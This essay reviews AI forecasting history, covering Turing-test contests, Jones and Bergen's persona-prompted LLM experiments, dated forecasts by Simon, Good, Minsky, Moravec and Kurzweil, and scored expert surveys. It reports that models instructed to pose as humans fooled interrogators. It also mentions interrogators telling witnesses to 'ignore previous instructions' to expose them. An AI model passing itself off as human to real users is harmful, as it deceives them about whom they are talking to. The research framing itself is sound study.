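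Marvin Minsky disliked the contest so much that he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop it. According to an account quoted in Texas A&M University course slides, Loebner reasoned that the contest would end once somebody won the main prize, so he declared Minsky a co-sponsor and suggested raising the prize to $100,100. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more positive, writing in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008) that the contests had produced important observations nobody had anticipated.

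The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, and the programs then did badly. Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude that at the end of the century the entries were nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged. His prediction had therefore failed by its deadline, though "about fifty years" allows for several more years.

### Elbot and Eugene Goostman

In the 2008 contest, at the University of Reading, each judge had five minutes to type to a program and a person side by side, as in Turing's game. A program called Elbot fooled 3 of the 12 judges, or 25 per cent, and fooling one more would have taken it past Turing's figure. Elbot often joked about being a robot, which some judges may have taken for a person's sense of humour. Twelve rounds are too few to measure its success rate accurately, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to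 57 per cent.

Researchers at Reading then organised larger tests. Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled judges 29 per cent of the time at Bletchley Park in 2012. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, it fooled 10 of 30 judges, or 33 per cent, again in five-minute conversations alongside a person. The university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, and BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* repeats the claim.

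The announcement treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, which he never intended. Many critics also objected that Goostman posed as a foreign child, whose odd grammar and ignorance judges would excuse. That objection is weaker, since Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". IEEE Spectrum points out that these could include pretending to be a foreigner, although Proudfoot still denies that Goostman passed.

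The program was also easy to catch. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered somewhere between two and four. Turing said in his 1951 talk to the '51 Society that an elaborate machine that couldn't learn would give itself away by making the same sort of mistake "over and over again". A judge with five minutes to divide between two conversations may not see enough mistakes to notice the pattern.

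Goostman's 33 per cent meets Turing's figure if that figure is taken literally, but the result came fourteen years late and rests on only thirty judgements. Its makers had written most of its rules and replies by hand, so learning was probably not necessary to reach 30 per cent in a short game. This suggests that Turing's figure was a low standard.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Large language models did much better, at first in an easier version of the game in which a person talks to one partner and says whether it is human. People judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. This version is easier because the person has nobody to compare the machine with and may call most partners human. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

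Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested newer models against a human competitor in every round. They released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competitor.

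The interrogator saw two chat windows and wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that they wouldn't arrive impossibly fast. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B with two prompts, or sets of written instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions given to the human players. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They tested GPT-4o with only the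 basic prompt, and included a version of ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

| Machine | Win rate overall (%) | Interrogator accuracy overall (%) | Accuracy among students (%) | Accuracy among Prolific participants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 72.8 | 27.2 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56.3 | 43.7 | 54.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38.2 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 52.9 |
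| GPT-4.5 without persona | 35.5 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 57.9 |
| ELIZA | 23.3 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21.6 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

These percentages come from the published counts of wins and losses, though the paper itself gives GPT-4o 21 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was the human far more often than the real person did, and Llama did so about as often as the real person. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators can't reliably pick out the human, and by this standard both models passed with the persona.

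That standard has a weakness, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Llama won 45 per cent of its 108 games against students, so its true win rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 55 per cent. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was clearly above 50 per cent in both groups.

Five minutes is also very short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each fifteen minutes long, with 205 new Prolific participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59.3 per cent of its games and Llama 55.6 per cent, so interrogators were right 40.7 and 44.4 per cent of the time. ELIZA won only 16.8 per cent, so interrogators were right in 83.2 per cent of its games.

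Llama had won 64.7 per cent of its five-minute games against Prolific participants, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little. But the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups of people weren't the same. These results don't show whether an hour of questioning would expose the models.

### Applying Turing's 70 per cent

With the persona, every model easily kept interrogator accuracy below Turing's 70 per cent, in both five-minute groups and in the fifteen-minute games.

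Without the persona, whether GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's figure depended on who the interrogators were. Both met it overall, with interrogators right 64.5 per cent of the time about GPT-4.5 and 61.8 per cent about Llama. They also met it among Prolific participants, but missed it among students, who were right 72.3 and 73.6 per cent of the time. ELIZA came close among Prolific participants, who were right 72.6 per cent of the time. Just two more wins would have been enough in each of these three near misses, so they are weak evidence of which machines can reach the figure.

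The students may have done better because they had more in common with each other and could ask about things like campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Turing spoke of an "average interrogator" but never said who the average should cover.

Turing didn't say that a machine had to win half its games either. Copeland points out in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper that the parlour game with a man and a woman is part of the scoring. If the men in that game fooled interrogators 40 per cent of the time, the standard for the machine would be 40 per cent. Jones and Bergen didn't run the parlour game, so they can't apply this standard.

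Turing's prediction therefore came true about twenty-five years late, or about fourteen if Goostman's thirty judgements are enough. In 1952 he said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand any chance with no questions barred. Language models did it in 73, so that estimate was too long, unless he meant much longer or more expert questioning.

### Was the persona prompt coaching?

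The persona added 37 percentage points to GPT-4.5's win rate and 18 to Llama's. This seems to go against Turing's expectation that a machine that had learned would show human fallibility without special "coaching".

Language models do make mistakes without coaching, but often not the ones people make. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A language model has read far more than any person could, and its developers have usually trained it to be a polite and helpful assistant. Much of the persona's coaching was probably needed to hide the effects of that reading and training.

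The prompt didn't break Turing's rules. He wrote in 1950 that a machine programmed for the imitation game would give wrong answers to arithmetic problems "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". Jones and Bergen add that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

Still, somebody had to work out what would seem human. GPT-4.5 without the persona didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. Among Prolific participants, though, neither model's win rate without the persona was significantly below 50 per cent, so Dolan (2026) goes too far in saying, in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models'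 success depended entirely on the prompt.

The persona prompt is hand-written, but it is a very small part of the system. It works only because the model has already learned how shy young people write online. ELIZA hadn't learned this, so it couldn't have used the same instructions.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Turing expected interrogators to ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning 12 per cent of the time. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style.

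Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told a witness to ignore its previous instructions, although few tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who used these methods may simply have been better interrogators. Knowing a lot about language models, or using chatbots often, made no consistent difference to accuracy.

From this, Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids their idea of a machine. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a character, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether those witnesses would have done as well as the model if they had also played a shy 19-year-old.

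It also explains some of ELIZA's wins. One interrogator judged ELIZA to be the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". Weizenbaum's program hadn't changed in any important way since the 1960s, but people now expected machines to be polite and fluent.

Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. This doesn't quite follow, because a rude program could win most of its games with very little ability if interrogators strongly believed that no machine was ever rude. But in practice ELIZA never got near 50 per cent, and Goostman's best result was 33 per cent.

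A more theoretical objection is that a machine could pass without thinking at all, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed this out in 1956. But if an interrogator can choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, there are 10^30 possible conversations after ten turns, and the table needs a reply for each. According to Gonçalves, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated that a table using all the storage capacity of the known universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. Copeland replies that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, where nobody can build such a machine.

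So a machine that converses convincingly for fifteen minutes must be working out its replies in some more efficient way, which is some evidence of intelligence. But interrogators rarely gave the models hard problems, and difficult mathematics is a better test of a model's reasoning than small talk.

### A thought experiment?

Gonçalves thinks it is a mistake to run Turing's game with human judges. He points out that Turing kept changing the players and conditions, and compares the game to Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. On his reading, Turing used the game to argue that machines could be intelligent, and the real proof would be a machine that learned to do well at tasks once thought to be only for humans. Turing did write that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment. But he immediately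 asked what people should do to make it succeed, and turned to learning machines.

By this standard, Gonçalves concluded in 2024 that language models had already passed, before anyone had published a successful three-party test. He added that they are not what Turing hoped for, because they learn inefficiently and use enormous amounts of energy compared with a child's brain.

This reading explains why Turing was so relaxed about the details of the game, but not why he gave a percentage, a time limit and a date, which have no use in a pure thought experiment. In 1952 he also worried that jurors might answer "machine" every time, which is a problem only if somebody holds the test. The game can be an argument and still include a forecast that people can check.

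### Speaking of machines as thinking

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A poll is a sensible way to test this, because the prediction is about what people will say, although Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

When the BBC asked listeners about the broadcast discussion in 1952, some objected that thinking was "the God-given prerogative of man", or that a computer would never be more than a clever mass of metal, according to IEEE Spectrum. By 2000 people would say that a slow computer was "thinking", but few meant it literally, and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 had started a public argument about whether the machine thought. The prediction had therefore failed by its deadline.

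Usage has since moved a long way towards it. AI companies now sell "thinking" as a feature. OpenAI called one version of its 2025 model GPT-5 Thinking, and Anthropic gave its Claude models an "extended thinking" setting. People use the word, often without quotation marks, for the reasoning text a model generates before its answer.

Public opinion on whether machines think is harder to measure, because surveys usually ask about something close to thinking. In a 2025 survey by Elon University in North Carolina, about half of Americans who use language models said the models were smarter than themselves. In a survey the same year by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45 per cent of respondents believed that a chatbot answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, which few people would call thinking.

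People are much more doubtful that machines have feelings. In a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, the median American gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1 per cent. This doesn't count directly against Turing, since someone can consistently say that a machine thinks but feels nothing.

Educated opinion also remains divided about whether machines think. "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of models trained to reason step by step collapsed on harder versions of several puzzles. Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. People can now talk about machines thinking and be understood, but they can still expect to be contradicted.

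## Individual forecasts with dates, 1957–2000

Turing's forecast for the imitation game came true fourteen to twenty-five years late. Later researchers often set shorter deadlines for harder achievements, and most of them were wrong by a wider margin.

### Simon's four predictions

The best-known forecasts come from a speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

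- the world chess champion would be a computer, unless the rules kept it out
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics
- critics would accept that music written by a computer had considerable aesthetic value
- most psychological theories would be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of their reasoning. They said that most important decisions in an organisation are ill-structured, meaning that the goal is vague or nobody has a procedure that is sure to reach it. They believed that researchers now knew how to program computers to tackle such problems with rules of thumb, and even to learn to do so. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the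 letter O, another that designed small electric motors, the Logic Theorist, and the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. In making their forecasts, they therefore assumed that a few early successes would spread quickly to much harder problems, an assumption Dreyfus later attacked.

Chess took forty years instead of the ten Simon had predicted. In a June 1994 interview with the magazine Omni (Stewart 1994, *Omni Interview*), he admitted that he had been wrong about chess "by a factor of four", which moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He explained that he had expected such an exciting field to attract much more effort than it did. More effort would surely have helped, but Deep Blue depended on chips that nobody could have made in 1967.

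Simon claimed that the other three predictions had come true on time, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. As evidence for the music prediction, he said that he had played recordings of two computer compositions, the Illiac Suite and the Computer Cantata, to several professional musicians without identifying them, and that the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. This is a lower standard than the prediction's, which was that critics would accept the music as having considerable value. By the lower standard the prediction was hardly a forecast, because the 1957 speech had already mentioned a competent judge who found the ILLIAC's music interesting.

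He also softened the prediction about mathematics. In the interview, a computer had only to prove a significant theorem, while in 1957 it also had to discover the theorem, which had to be new. The nearest case by 1967 was a minor result in lattice theory that a program proved with a mathematician's guidance. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had posed it. In psychology, programs such as the General Problem Solver influenced research on thinking, though most theories were never written as programs. None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967 as originally worded.

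In emails with Rapaport, Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

People who doubted the machines misjudged chess too. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. But he had also written that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book" (quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*), and by 1979 he had changed his mind. Even in 1997 the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue quite easily, as he admits in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997).

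### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser thinks the context makes this reading less clear, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

In economics, comparative advantage means being relatively better at one job than at another. Suppose a machine checks a hundred invoices in the time a clerk checks ten, and repairs two pumps in the time a mechanic repairs one. The machine is ten times as fast as a person at invoices but only twice as fast at pumps, so an owner with few machines will put them on the invoices and leave the pumps to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough, irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with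 customers face to face.

This qualifies Simon's forecast about employment. It doesn't limit his claim about what machines would be able to do, because people can have a comparative advantage even where machines are better at everything. Simon himself separated the two, introducing the claim about machines' abilities with "technologically" and the one about employment with "economically". The economic forecast held up well, but the technological one failed because no machine in 1980 could do the work of a cook or a journalist.

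### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good was unusual in giving margins of error. In 1959 he thought people would probably build a "really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If they did, he guessed it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one, starting an "explosion" of progress that would leave people with no need to work.

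In 1962 he gave 1978 as his date. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years had involved human forms, so the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building a machine equivalent to a baby would mostly be a matter of money, and one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. He put the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1), or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

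By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, so the expected wait had grown by four years. He described the machine differently for different dates, and "really useful" is vague enough that a generous judge might accept the expert systems of the 1980s. But none of those systems set off an intelligence explosion, and no ultraintelligent machine existed by 2004, the end of his last range.

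### Minsky and the quotation in Life

At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had also written that year that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016.

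He made a firmer prediction in 1967, writing that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction did not come true by then.

In a November 1970 Life magazine article about the robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much shorter forecast to Minsky. He quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which would supposedly become a genius a few months later. Darrach added that other researchers thought this might be wishful thinking and asked for fifteen years.

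Minsky denied having said it. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, he wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser had not found a copy. There are good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelt Shakey's name and called Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely move along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

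Minsky later said that in those days he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977. The early optimism had failed by then, so neither remark is good evidence of what they believed in 1970. The Life quotation shouldn't count as a forecast by Minsky, but the prediction he published in 1967 was also wrong.

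### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to replace this kind of guesswork with a calculation. In 1998 he compared the human retina with robot vision programs and estimated that matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions a second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large, he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. A fast personal computer of the time was about 100,000 times too slow, a gap of 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, closing that gap would take 25 years, until 2023. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

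Even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change the forecast little. If the brain does a thousand times as much computation as estimated, computers need ten more doublings, which adds only fifteen years. The step from hardware to intelligence is more doubtful. Muehlhauser found that most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to take longer than hardware, and that every estimate he had seen of the extra time was a guess. He cites a 2015 calculation by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, that on Moravec's assumptions one could already rent the computing power of a brain for about $3 an hour, though nobody then knew how to turn it into a human-level machine.

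The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected an affordable computer to reach that speed by about 2019. A graphics card costing about $1,000 that year performed roughly 10^13 operations a second at standard precision, so even several together fell far short.

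Kurzweil proposed a broader law of accelerating returns, which covered the evolution of life as well as technology. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and the industrial revolution could have started much earlier or later, so they thought the general law was almost certainly wrong. The trend in computing passed the same test because it had already continued through several changes of technology.

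Armstrong and colleagues also had nine volunteers check the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book, divided into 172 statements. Predictions that came true by 2011 counted. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 27 per cent were "true" and 15 per cent "weakly true". The researchers considered this impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil had given himself much higher scores, 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, so they trusted his model more than his assessment of his own predictions.

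Ray Kurzweil's most famous forecast is that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002 that this would happen, and the bet is still open. Its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so the five- and fifteen-minute tests that language models have passed don't settle it.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
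| Simon, 1957 | Computer chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | Computer music that critics value | 1967 | Simon claimed success, by a lower standard |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved | About 1992–1997 | Missed |
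| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to Life, 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied the quotation |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware as powerful as a brain | 2020s | Roughly on course by his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 172 statements about technology | 2009 | 42 per cent of judgements true or weakly true |
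| Kurzweil, 2002 | Machine passes a two-hour Turing test | 2029 | Open |

### How typical the optimists were

Most early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level AI at all, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. A survey avoids some of this bias. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near machine intelligence, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. He published the results the following year. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said longer. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

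The first two groups, who gave 59 per cent of the answers, predicted too early a date, since no computer had reached that level by 2022. The third group, a large minority of the specialists, was far more cautious than Good or Minsky and was right, at least about the first fifty years. The survey didn't record how confident the respondents were. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

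Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was real, peaking between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it by relying on quotations such as Simon's from 1960 and the one in Life. He also thought the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. The collection of forecasts he examined included only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's, and all three extrapolated from computer hardware. If he is right, the common complaint that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI is based largely on one period of about seventeen years.

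### "Always twenty years away"

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had gathered the collection from online sources going back to 1950. Armstrong and colleagues summarised the results in 2014. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even excluding those after 2100. Over a third of the forecasters placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. The analysis found no support for some critics' suspicion that people chose dates just early enough for AI to save them from death.

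The clustering is real but moderate. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, a ten-year window would contain a fifth of them. Muehlhauser suggests that the dates cluster because people who have no idea when something will happen feel that less than ten years is too soon and that more than fifty sounds overconfident. He estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

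A predicted date that keeps moving back doesn't by itself prove bias. If AI had a constant 3.4 per cent chance of arriving each year, a perfect forecaster would always give it an even chance of arriving within twenty years. But the chance of sixty years passing without it would be one in eight, so anyone who had assumed 3.4 per cent since the 1950s should have lowered their estimate.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the spreadsheet column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a forecast, including whether it relied on expert intuition. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession, people working specifically on general AI expected it earlier than other AI researchers did, and outsiders expected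 it later. These differences don't show that the experts' dates were better.

Another weakness of the collection is that many of its forecasts came from just a few groups. Muehlhauser looked at 65 of them and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups influence each other, so the 65 forecasts amount to far fewer independent opinions.

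Armstrong and colleagues blamed the poor record mainly on the nature of the task. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable problems, and people forecasting human-level AI had neither. They thought the founders' optimism had been reasonable in the 1950s, because the founders had a record of breaking down difficult problems and computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody had yet discovered that understanding an English sentence, which a child finds easy, would be much harder for a machine.

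### Did the advocates of learning choose better dates?

Among the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s, Turing and Good favoured learning, while Simon and Minsky put more weight on reasoning and search. A rough measure of their accuracy is the time an achievement took divided by the time the forecaster allowed. This ratio is between 1.3 and 1.5 for Turing's imitation game and 4 for Simon's chess champion. Good's 1962 forecast allowed sixteen years for an ultraintelligent machine, and after 64 years there is none, so his ratio is also 4 and rising. Minsky's 1967 forecast has reached about 2. Of the two who favoured learning, Turing did best of all four, but Good has done no better than Simon and worse than Minsky.

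Four people are too few to show a difference. Even if Turing and Good had both beaten Simon and Minsky, that would happen by chance one time in six. Turing and Good had also worked together during the war, so their views weren't independent. The four predicted achievements also differed in difficulty, since winning some short imitation games is far easier than reaching ultraintelligence.

It is also hard to sort people into two camps. In 1983 Simon had questioned why machines should learn at all. In 1997, writing with Toshinori Munakata, he argued that knowledge of chess explained most of Deep Blue's improvement over the previous year. Its speed had doubled, but because it had four or five continuations to consider at each turn, this let it look less than half a turn further ahead. His conclusion, included in Seirawan and colleagues, was that people could not keep supplying such knowledge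 by hand and that giving Deep Blue the ability to learn should be a high priority. Stockfish's developers later showed how much a chess program could gain from learning.

The strongest systems of the 2020s fit Good's description of a large, parallel, trained network. But his date was wrong by decades, because it depended on how much computing power and training such a network would need, and he had no way to measure either.

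## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 2016–2026

Simon, Good and Minsky each chose their own questions and dates, so their records are hard to compare. Since 2016, researchers have put the same questions to hundreds of people and asked for probabilities, which Michie's 1972 survey didn't record. Enough of those questions now have answers to score the forecasts.

### How to score a probability

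The Brier score measures how far a probability forecast was from what happened. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a program a 70 per cent chance of winning a contest scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it wins and 0.7², or 0.49, if it loses. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better.

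Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. The rule also rewards honesty. If the program really has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a forecaster who says so has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 expected for one who claims a win is certain.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

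Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) checked the surveyed researchers' median answers in February 2023. Levermore judged that laboratories had achieved 10 of the tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had judged the overall pace well.

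The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore treated each forecast as a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance. AI had achieved six tasks that he counted as 10 per cent chances, and these account for about 70 per cent of the total penalty in his table. Five of the six involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a computer game. AI had not achieved four tasks that he counted as even chances: three involving video games (StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in twenty minutes) and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that text and code had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

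The score of 0.21 is less impressive given that assigning all 32 tasks the same 31 per cent chance would have scored just as well, although that percentage could only have been known in hindsight. The researchers' ordering of the tasks did contain some information, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average.

Levermore had reservations about his own scoring. He counted only achievements that laboratories had made public, so the true number could be higher, and some of his verdicts were judgement calls. He was 90 per cent confident that the number achieved was between 7 and 15. He mostly rounded down, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were and probably worsened their score. He also had only eight forecasts of 50 per cent or more, and he saw no clear evidence that people who forecast well over a few years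 also do so over decades.

### The same tasks after ten years

Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of ten years, so about half of them should have been feasible by mid-2026. Levermore counted six as already feasible by February 2023.

A 5 km race on city streets between a two-legged robot and the fastest human runners is probably a seventh. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than any person has run that distance. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under twelve minutes, compared with a human record of over twelve and a half. The previous year's winning robot took two hours and forty minutes. The robots ran in their own lane, so this was not quite the race the survey described, but the forecast was very close.

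The Lego milestone seems to be arriving later than forecast. It required a robot to assemble any set from its pieces and instructions, using hardware not built specially for the job. Robots have assembled simple brick models in demonstrations, but no company appears to have publicly shown one that can build whatever set it is given.

The song is harder to judge. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an apparently AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped an American chart of country music downloads. Topping that chart takes only a few thousand sales and is much easier than reaching the national top forty. But the survey's criterion was a song "good enough" to reach the top forty, and a song could meet it without the publicity needed to chart there.

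The researchers' least accurate forecast was for the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Their median estimate was that AI would match the best entrants in 35 years, or by 2051, and they gave only a 10 per cent chance of this by 2031. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The 2024 problems were already public, and DeepSeek arranged its own marking. But the next month the start-up Axiom Math reported computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems in the new 2025 contest, some of them finished after the time limit. By either result, AI matched the best entrants less than ten years after the forecast.

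### Why the 2022 panel did worse

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his grading, the 2016 panel's forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. AI achieved nine tasks sooner than the 2022 panel's median forecast and none later. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon.

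Some of the tasks had been done before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 panel's median forecast for that task was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. That assumption can't explain why the panel expected a wait of between four and ten years for the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey.

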